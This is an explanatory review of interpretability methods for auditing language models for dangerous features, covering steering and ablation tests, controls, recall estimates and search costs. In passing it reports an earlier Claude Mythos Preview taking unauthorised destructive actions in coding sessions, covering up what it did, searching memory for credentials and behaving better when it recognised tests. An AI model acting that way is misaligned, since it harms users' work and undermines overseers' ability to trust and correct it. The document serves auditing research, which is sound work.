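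Suppose h is (3, 1), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is 2. Steering with a strength of 5 gives (6, 5), and ablation gives (1.8, −0.6). If g is (0.5, 0.25), then g · dᵢ is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Attribution therefore predicts that ablation would lower the score by 1.

The prediction is exact only if the gradient is constant between the feature's current value and zero. If the score rises with the feature up to a value of 1 and then levels off, the gradient at a value of 2 is zero. The feature's attribution would then be zero, although ablating the feature would remove its whole effect on the score.

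Attribution is useful as a first screen because one gradient calculation scores every feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with about 2 million features, and testing each in a separate run would take too much compute. They measured each feature relative to its average level and compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. Subtracting one attribution from the other removes much of what the two answers share.

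One test of attribution used a model that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on inaccurate health information. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers to pick the 100 features with the largest attribution differences, then steered with each one. Compared with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, more of these features changed the rate of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The researchers found the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature for political argument ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

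This screen needs only one model, unlike a comparison between versions. It also needs examples of the behaviour, preferably ones the model produced itself, because attribution works by estimating which active features led to a particular answer. If the dangerous behaviour is rare, there may be fewer than 35 pairs available.

### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient to cause the behaviour in a given context, by adding it where the model would otherwise behave well and checking whether the behaviour appears. Ablation tests whether the feature is necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Many features are probably neither strictly sufficient nor strictly necessary.

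In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) carried out a validation in stages on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Munigety first stated hypotheses, then extracted features and intervened on them, and finally tested on new prompts and estimated how well the features would work as monitors.

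For each of 16 names, an SAE had a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer and much weaker when it was the distractor. Ablating one of these features reduced the correct name's lead over the distractor by 0.67 logits on average. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability.) With a typical lead of 3.7 logits, that lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 40 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Other prompts were almost unaffected. Even with 15 such features ablated at once, the model was right on 98% of prompts, so the features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary.

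The most selective features were not the most influential. Among ten features, selectivity and the effect of ablation had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time, and the least selective feature also had one of the smaller effects. This evidence is too weak to show that selective features matter less, but it is a good reason not to rank features by selectivity alone.

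Rewording the prompts exposed a more serious problem. The features' activations fell by only 10–20%, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and for the name Sid from 0.85 to 0.08. A monitor using these features would still work on the new wording, but ablating them would often do little to change the model's answer.

### Backups and counterweights

Ablation can also understate a feature's importance because other parts of the model compensate. In the same name task, three attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer) help supply the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's original lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

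In the intact model, a completely dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate twice:

cᵤ = e(u, with S removed) − e(u, with S intact)

Each candidate head's score is the size of the change in the output when it is removed after the main heads are gone, minus the size of the change when it is removed from the intact model. If these changes are 0.40 and 0.02, the head scores 0.38 and is probably a backup. This score picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, chosen because they did similar damage, lowered the AUROC to about 0.40. An analyst must therefore identify the main components before looking for their backups.

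Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components don't switch on at all. They studied four open models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of doses λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is a neutral midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict:

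E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those had a negative slope γ. The researchers call these 52 counterweights. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the normal model, opposing the verdict, and 0.5 at a dose of 0, supporting it. Its opposition fades along with the signal it opposes, but someone who compares only those two points could mistake this for a backup switching on. The researchers selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

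A suspicious feature may contribute to the behaviour even if ablating it has only a small effect. Another feature may compensate for the loss of a concealment feature, or the concealment feature may be one of several narrow features that split from a broader one, like the eleven for San Francisco. Ablating related features together and testing several doses would make such cases easier to spot.

### Controls

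A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. Anthropic used a similar control when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Subtracting directions for awareness of being tested made an early version misbehave moderately more in simulated audits. Control directions, made from pairs of irrelevant sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

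Random directions are a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses. Another real feature is a stronger control. Liu and Deng ablated features whose directions pointed to a coherent group of output words. They compared each with a control feature that didn't point to such a group but came from the same layer, had the same length and was active at the same position. The feature that pointed to a coherent group had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88–100% of pairs. Across the layers tested, the median change was 0.8–7.1 logits, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the controls. For a feature about concealment, neighbouring features for privacy or surprise parties would be a more demanding comparison.

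The causal test should also use new prompts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train the SAE, 20% to interpret features and 20% to test interventions. Its test for association with a concept rejected all 16 null cases, where there was nothing to find, but passing that test didn't guarantee that a feature had the specific causal role its label suggested.

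Steering at several strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily, levels off or reverses. Researchers have to check that the model still writes coherently at each strength, because deception also stops when the model produces nonsense. Anthropic limited its test-awareness steering to a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle layer, roughly the highest strength at which broken outputs remained negligible.

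Testing many features also produces false positives, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that causal interventions don't solve this problem. If an analyst steers with 1,000 irrelevant features and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. A second test on fresh prompts would remove most of them.

### Destructive actions in real coding sessions

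Anthropic's study of destructive actions by an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the closest published example of a causal test on the kind of behaviour a safety search looks for. It covered hard-to-undo actions that the user hadn't properly authorised, such as overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question.

The researchers found real cases of destructive actions in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model write new continuations, with and without steering. This kept the context realistic up to the decision and let them sample that decision repeatedly. The steering directions they tried included SAE features, emotion vectors derived from stories about characters feeling a given emotion, and persona vectors derived from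 prompting models to act with different personalities.

Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personas such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made them less common. The model wrote less deliberation when steered towards the positive emotions and more when steered towards the others. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think about the risks.

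The researchers then checked transcripts without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts, while negative emotions and careful personas were less active. Steering can force a model into states it would never reach by itself, so finding the same pattern without steering makes the result more convincing, though neither result shows that the model felt relaxed. Steering may still change deliberation and destructiveness separately, although Anthropic also found that deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely.

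Anthropic had less success using internal features to explain why some kinds of misconduct became more common during post-training. In some cases a simple search of the training data for key phrases or commands worked better, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour. So even when a feature is part of the mechanism, the most useful fix may be to the training data.

### Why suppressing a "dangerous" feature can backfire

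A developer trying to make the model safer might well suppress frustration and paranoia. Judging by Anthropic's results, doing so would probably make destructive actions more common.

Features for transgression are even harder to use safely. As described earlier, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less for login credentials, often because it refused. Subtracting the same feature also reduced the search, but because the model no longer considered looking in the computer's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

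Anthropic suggests that at low strength the idea of the act becomes more salient, while at high strength the feature's negative connotation leads the model to refuse. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented negative, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Their cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. This resemblance is slight but well above chance, since random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

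This explains how suppression could backfire. In an invented example, a model takes a forbidden action 5% of the time when the feature's value is 0, 30% at 2, and 3% at 6, where it usually refuses. If the value is normally 6 in a dangerous situation and a developer reduces it to 2, the action becomes ten times as common. Removing the feature entirely would still raise the rate from 3% to 5%. Subtracting the feature did help in the credential case, but a developer can't know whether it will help or backfire without testing several strengths in several contexts.

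### Editing a plan in words

Natural language autoencoders allow a causal test without an SAE feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asking for a rhyming second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit.

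The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations, took the difference and added it to the model's own activation at the line break:

Δ = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor ‖h‖ scales the change to the length of the original activation, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers.

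The new rhymes are stronger evidence than the absence of "rabbit", because any strong disturbance might have disrupted the original plan, but few would have replaced it with "mouse". The researchers judged the steering successful only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. The plan in Opus may be spread over several tokens, or it may matter more at another layer.

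An auditor could use the same method on a description that mentions avoiding detection, by rewriting that part and checking whether the model becomes more open. If it did not, the result would be hard to interpret, because the edit often failed even for a simple rhyme. The passage might also be one of the tool's invented details, in which case editing it should have no specific effect.

### Testing with very few examples

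For a rare feature, there may be too few natural examples for a convincing test. Suppose an analyst knows four contexts in which a dangerous feature is active, and ablation reduces the bad behaviour in all four. If ablation had no real effect, each context would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance that all four would change in the same direction is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

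This is a two-sided sign test, and the p-value is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If all contexts agree, five give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the analyst needs at least six. If the feature was one of 1,000 candidates and the analyst corrects for that by dividing the threshold by 1,000, the minimum rises to 16. A one-sided test would halve each p-value, but it requires predicting the direction of the effect in advance, which is risky when features for transgression can increase or decrease the behaviour.

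Real cases can be too few to show a statistically significant effect. Anthropic examined two transcripts in which earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. Even if ablating a feature had prevented both cover-ups, the sign test would give p = 0.5.

Sampling a context many times can show whether a feature matters in that context. If the model conceals its actions in 60 of 200 continuations of a transcript normally and in 20 of 200 with the feature ablated, the feature almost certainly matters in that transcript. But all 400 continuations come from one context, so they don't show whether the effect would occur in others.

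Setting examples aside for the causal test makes the shortage worse. A feature active on one token in 100 million is active on about ten tokens in a billion. Under a 60/20/20 split, six of those go to training the SAE, two to interpreting the feature and two to testing it. The analyst may have to reuse examples and accept weaker evidence, or write new ones.

### Artificial contexts

Writing new contexts can provide enough examples, but the model may recognise them as tests. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to do this far more often in simulated audits than in ordinary coding sessions. An ablation that seems to prevent deception in an artificial scenario may instead have changed how the model responds to being tested. Making the contexts more realistic helps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with test inputs, their tool found less awareness of being tested.

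Artificial contexts can also be too similar. If one language model writes 50 scenarios about concealment, they may share a plot and a style, and so provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests. This could matter a lot, since changing only the sentence structure halved the effect of ablation in Munigety's rewording experiment.

Anthropic cut real transcripts short, which keeps more of the original situation, but the text before the cut may already contain signs of the coming misconduct. Anthropic raises this concern about its own comparison with the pretrained model, which may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing a slightly misaligned transcript. Cutting earlier would test this, although the model would then reach the critical decision less often.

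As a compromise, the analyst can make variants of the few real transcripts by changing a detail such as the file name, user or task, then confirm that the feature is still active in them without steering. The analyst can use the variants to choose the steering strength and the measure of success, and keep at least some of the originals for the final test. If ablation works in 40 variants but in none of those originals, the feature probably doesn't explain the behaviour that prompted the search.

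## How much does a search miss, and what does it cost to miss less?

A search can lose a dangerous feature at four stages. The dictionary may not contain it, the ranking may put it too low for anyone to see, the analyst may judge it harmless, or the causal test may fail to confirm it. Suppose the dictionary contains 60% of a model's dangerous features, the ranking brings 70% of those to an analyst, the analyst recognises 90% of the ones that come up, and causal tests confirm 80% of those. Recall is then

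0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

None of these figures is terrible, but together they mean the search misses 70% of the dangerous features. Improving the weakest stage would help most. A complete dictionary would raise recall from 30% to 50%, while a perfect analyst would raise it only to 34%.

Each stage's figure must come from features that passed the previous stage. If a team measures one stage on easier features, the product of the figures will be too high, and rare features are often left out of tests. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, but could measure the sensitivity of only 2,061. The others were too rare, or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text around them.

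Estimating what a search missed requires information beyond the flagged items themselves. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside the selected set can't put any useful limit on the number of relevant items outside it. If a search flags 50 features and 10 are dangerous, the other 12 million could contain none or thousands, and the 50 labels would be the same either way.

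### Planted items

If a search finds 8 out of 10 planted behaviours, its estimated recall is 80%. But with only 10 behaviours, the true recall could be as low as 49% (95% confidence limit).

The estimate assumes that planted items are as hard to find as real ones, but narrow finetuning leaves traces that can make them much easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an auditing agent that saw these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. For any tool that compares activations, recall measured on such models is probably higher than recall on real items. Adding ordinary text to the finetuning data reduces these traces, but sometimes the model then learns the planted behaviour less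 well.

### The rule of three

A random sample can put an upper bound on the rate of dangerous items even if it contains none. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n harmless items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n harmless items an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

The limit is far too loose for rare features. If an analyst inspected 1,000 random features and found none dangerous, that would show only that the rate is below 0.3%, so a dictionary of 12 million could still contain almost 36,000 dangerous ones. To show that fewer than 20 remain, the analyst would need to inspect 1.8 million random features (3 × 12,000,000/20) and find none dangerous, which would take 30,000 hours at a minute each.

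Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out the possibility that a search missed m items among the N₀ it excluded takes a number of labels proportional to N₀/m. This holds even if the audit adapts as it goes and labels on flagged items don't count toward the total. They also warn against confusing a low rate of misses with high recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant and missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be only 50%.

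The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the analyst recognises every danger. An analyst who recognises only half of them can claim only the weaker limit of 6/n. The rule doesn't apply to red-teaming, because testers choose prompts to provoke bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that risks may still be high even when red teams identify none.

The rule is more practical for transcripts. To conclude that a behaviour occurs in at most one transcript in 100,000, we would have to check 300,000 random transcripts and find no examples. That is too many for people to read, but a language model could do it.

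### Good–Turing estimation

An analyst can also estimate how much a search has missed by counting the kinds of item that turn up only once. If a random sample of n items contains f₁ such kinds, the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen kind is about f₁/n. For example, if 12 kinds of misbehaviour appear only once in a random sample of 1,000 incidents, unseen kinds account for about 1.2% of all incidents.

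The 1.2% is a share of incidents, not a count of kinds, a distinction that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out formally. That share could be a single kind or a hundred much rarer ones, and the difference could matter a lot for safety.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen share by no more than

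1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 1,000 incidents and γ = 0.05, the limit on the error is 16 percentage points. It covers the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller, but a limit this wide can't support a claim that only 1.2% is missing.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by shared words leaves paraphrases in separate groups, which inflates the number of kinds seen once. Split features would have the same effect. The draws must also be independent and random. Applied to the results of a targeted search, the formula estimates how much more that search would find, leaving out dangers the search can't reach.

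### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of a later catch have marks. Two search teams can do something similar. If one team finds 20 dangerous features, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The second team found 15 dangerous features, including 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the dangerous features, there are about 50 in total. Together the teams found 29, so about 21 would still be missing.

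This formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every feature is equally easy to find. Teams that share a dictionary aren't independent, because they all miss the features it lacks. Suppose the model has 50 dangerous features but the dictionary contains only 30. If two teams independently find 20 and 15 of those 30, they will have about 20 × 15/30 = 10 in common. The formula then gives 20 × 15/10 = 30, which leaves out the 20 features missing from the dictionary.

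The estimate falls further when some features are easier to find than others. If each team finds 90% of ten easy features and 30% of twenty harder ones, each will find about 15, with about 10 in common. The estimate is then about 23, although the dictionary contains 30.

Separate dictionaries reduce this problem but make it harder to tell whether two teams have found the same thing. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features, changing only the random starting point, and only 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but some reappeared in almost none. These unstable features were active less than half as often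 as the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries cover much the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Two teams could therefore find the same danger but record it as two features with different directions. If they recognised only 3 of their 6 shared finds, the estimate would double to 100. Comparing the features' effects under steering should identify shared finds better than comparing their directions. Dictionaries trained on the same text would still tend to miss the same rare concepts, so it would be safer for one team to search a dictionary and the other to search neurons or transcripts.

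### When can a search stop?

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over all relevant documents in a lawsuit. Software ranks the documents, reviewers judge whether they are relevant, and the software uses those judgements to update the ranking. A party may have to show that it found, say, 80% of the relevant documents, and courts have penalised parties that missed a stated target. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), stopping rules based on random samples are preferred when a case requires a statistical guarantee.

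*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that the obvious rule for ending a document review stops too early on average. The rule is to collect a random sample of relevant documents in advance and stop once the review has found the target share of them. With ten sampled documents and a target of 50%, the review stops when it reaches the fifth, and by then it has found on average only about 45% of all relevant documents. The same bias affects teams that repeatedly check random samples of the unreviewed documents and stop at the first sample with no relevant ones. If each sample has a 30% chance of containing none by luck, a team has a 66% chance of stopping too soon within three checks.

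A valid alternative is the Target rule, which continues the review until it has found all ten sampled documents. Its inventors, Cormack and Grossman, calculated that this guarantees 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that the guarantee is slightly better, at just over 74%, because a review with 74% recall would include all ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). They generalise the rule to other targets. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the review can stop at any of these points:

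| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 22 | 21 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |

Larger samples cost more to collect but often save money overall, because the last few documents can be very hard to find. In one test, the most expensive of 100 reviews cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

For dangerous features, the obstacle is collecting the sample. In a document category where 0.24% of items were relevant, finding each relevant one meant judging about 410 irrelevant ones. If one feature in 600,000 is dangerous, as in the imaginary dictionary, collecting 14 at random would take about 8.4 million judgements. The rule is practical for common misbehaviour such as reward hacking. If half of all attempts contain it, about 28 random transcripts would supply the 14 examples. For rarer dangers, a team could use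 planted items instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to dangers as easy to find as the planted ones.

A team could also stop when further searching no longer seems worth the effort. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) tests such rules on patent searches and systematic reviews, where the rules generally gave better value than aiming for a fixed recall. To use them here, a team would have to put a value on finding a dangerous feature before knowing what it is.

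### The price of explaining and judging features

Language models have made it very cheap to label features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated that explaining a million features this way would cost $200. At that price, 12 million would cost $2,400.

Checking the labels costs more. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways for a model to score an explanation. In detection, the model predicts which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted. In simulation, it predicts the feature's value on every token. Embedding measures how similar the explanation and the passages are in meaning. The researchers also had people rate 81 explanations and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the human ranking, with 1 meaning the same order.

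| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700, depending on the version | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

These are 2024 prices, and all but the last are for Llama 70B. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, fuzzing would have cost $6,200. The choice of model also largely determines the cost in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), where describing all the features in one set for GPT-2 costs about $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, including $45 for scoring.

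*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for simulation, the step that scores explanations of safety features. The simulating model divides each text into segments and predicts only whether the feature is active in each, rather than predicting a value for every token. This generates about 55% fewer tokens. With eight segments, the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores. Weng and colleagues also compared the methods with human labels for 200 features. Because only the scoring step uses less compute, the saving for the whole search is less than 55%.

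Their results also show how much the choice of SAE can affect coverage. On one layer of a small Qwen model, an SAE with 200 active features per token yielded 1,160 safety-related features, while one with 20 yielded 366 and one with 2,000 yielded none. A team that picked a poor setting could lose most of its candidates before labeling any.

A high score from an AI judge doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Software had usually cropped the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and checked only whether the middle token was highlighted scored 97.9%, while the language models that read the explanation scored 83.8%. Both figures average the accuracy on correct and incorrect examples. Chen had to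 reconstruct the highlights, and the rule scored 88.0% when the uncertain ones were placed at random.

The few informative examples gave no sign that the AI judges used this shortcut. On passages where the shortcut was unavailable, one judge's predictions correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Explanations therefore contain useful information. But these studies test whether an explanation fits a feature, and provide little evidence about how often an AI judge would recognise a dangerous feature.

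### Which costs do agents reduce?

Agents can test and revise their explanations at low cost. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) measured a cost of $0.0061 per feature for an agent, compared with $0.0002 for a one-step label. The revised explanation beat the original for 64–83% of features, depending on the model that ran the agent.

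The agent can also look for features. In a small model designed to be easy to interpret, it rediscovered two of four neurons that researchers had found by hand. The manual analysis took about a day, and the agent took under two minutes. In a search for features of five language families in Gemma 2 2B, it proposed 8,353 candidates, of which an AI judge kept 69. Someone still had to supply groups of labelled prompts, so users still need to know roughly what to look for.

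Using AI to judge features could make random audits affordable. At $0.0061 each, the 1.8 million judgements required by the rule of three would cost about $11,000. But if the AI wrongly flagged 1% of harmless features, people would spend 300 hours checking about 18,000 false alarms at a minute each. If it recognised only half of the dangerous features, the sample would have to be twice as large, and measuring the share it misses would require examples of dangerous features, which the team may not have.

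A more thorough search takes more than extra reading. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues shows the explaining model 40 examples of each feature. Collecting that many for a feature active on one token in 12 million takes about 480 million tokens of text. Covering rarer concepts also requires training larger dictionaries. Even an agent that runs causal tests quickly can't produce more real cases of a behaviour that has occurred only twice.

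Filtering features before judging them saves money but lowers recall. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this on a model that predicts protein structures. Judging only the features that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries cut the cost per find from $1.69 to $0.33. Total spending fell from $28.76 to $2.94, which implies about 9 finds instead of 17. Such a filter could miss a larger share of rare dangerous features, because in GPT-2 the features that fail to reappear tend to be less active.

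### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | What the team must know first | What it searches | What it tends to miss | Analyst cost | Causal testing | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Nothing | Any pool | Almost everything rare | About 600,000 judgements per dangerous feature in the imaginary dictionary | Easy for features | None needed, since the cost follows from the rate |
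| Rare category detection | Often the number or size of the classes | Mainly activations | Concepts that don't form tight groups | 87–250 queries in tests on other data | Harder, because a group must first become a direction | Almost none |
| Anomaly search with expert ratings | What normal data look like | Activations or transcripts | Dangers that look ordinary | One unusual object per 12.5 labels in a galaxy search | Harder, for the same reason | For anomaly scores, but not for the rounds of ratings |
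| Search by concept, with features or probes | A description or examples of the danger | Features and transcripts | Dangers that nobody listed | Low after clustering, but Anthropic published no figures | Easy | Yes, including real training runs |
| Comparison with an earlier version | A version without the danger, and prompts that reveal the change | Features, neurons or activations | Dangers present in both versions | 1,000 steering tests for ten features in OpenAI's study | Easy | Yes, mostly after narrow finetuning |
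| Auditing agents | Little, though access to training data helps | Outputs, activations and data | Behaviours their prompts don't provoke | Computing, plus people to check wrong reports | Depends on the agent's tools | Yes, mostly on planted behaviours |

The resources listed in the table are not directly comparable. A query about a shellfish takes seconds, a steering test takes computing time, and a wrong audit report can take hours to check.

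### Spending 1,000 judgements

A fairer comparison gives each strategy the same dictionary and the same number of judgements. In the calculation below, † marks assumed numbers. The dictionary has 12 million working features, the number that Templeton and colleagues found, and 20† of them are dangerous. Those 20 are 60%† of the dangerous features in the model, so the model has about 33. Analysts recognise 90%† of the dangerous features they see, and causal tests confirm 80%† of those.

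For rare category detection, the calculation assumes that the search turns up dangerous features 230† times as often as random inspection does. Pelleg and Moore's search had about this advantage for its smallest class of sky objects. This is a high estimate for a large dictionary, where almost every feature is rare.

In the search by concept, analysts list 10† concepts and judge the 100† highest-ranked features for each. The list covers 50%† of the 20 dangerous features in the dictionary, and the ranking puts 70%† of those within the top 100. So the analysts see 20 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7 dangerous features.

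| Expected number | Random inspection | Rare category detection | Search by concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous features among the 1,000 judged | 0.0017 | 0.38 | 7 |
| Recognised by the analyst | 0.0015 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| Confirmed by a causal test | 0.0012 | 0.28 | 5.0 |
| Share of the model's dangerous features | 0.004% | 0.8% | 15% |

A team using random inspection would need about 830 such budgets for each confirmed find. With rare category detection, it would need three or four, even under that method's generous assumption.

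Judging the features may take less time than testing them. At a minute† each, the judgements take 17 hours. If analysts also wrongly accept 2%† of the harmless features, about 26 features from the search by concept go on to causal testing, 20 of them harmless. At four hours† per test, that takes another 105 hours.

The result of the search by concept depends heavily on the list of concepts. If the list covers only 10%† of the dangerous features instead of 50%, the expected number of confirmed finds falls from five to one. With the 50% list, judging more features for the same ten concepts could raise the expected number to at most 7.2. A list that covered all 20 dangerous features in the dictionary would raise it from five to about ten, if the ranking worked equally well for the added concepts. The search still could not find the other 13 dangerous features, because they are not in the dictionary.
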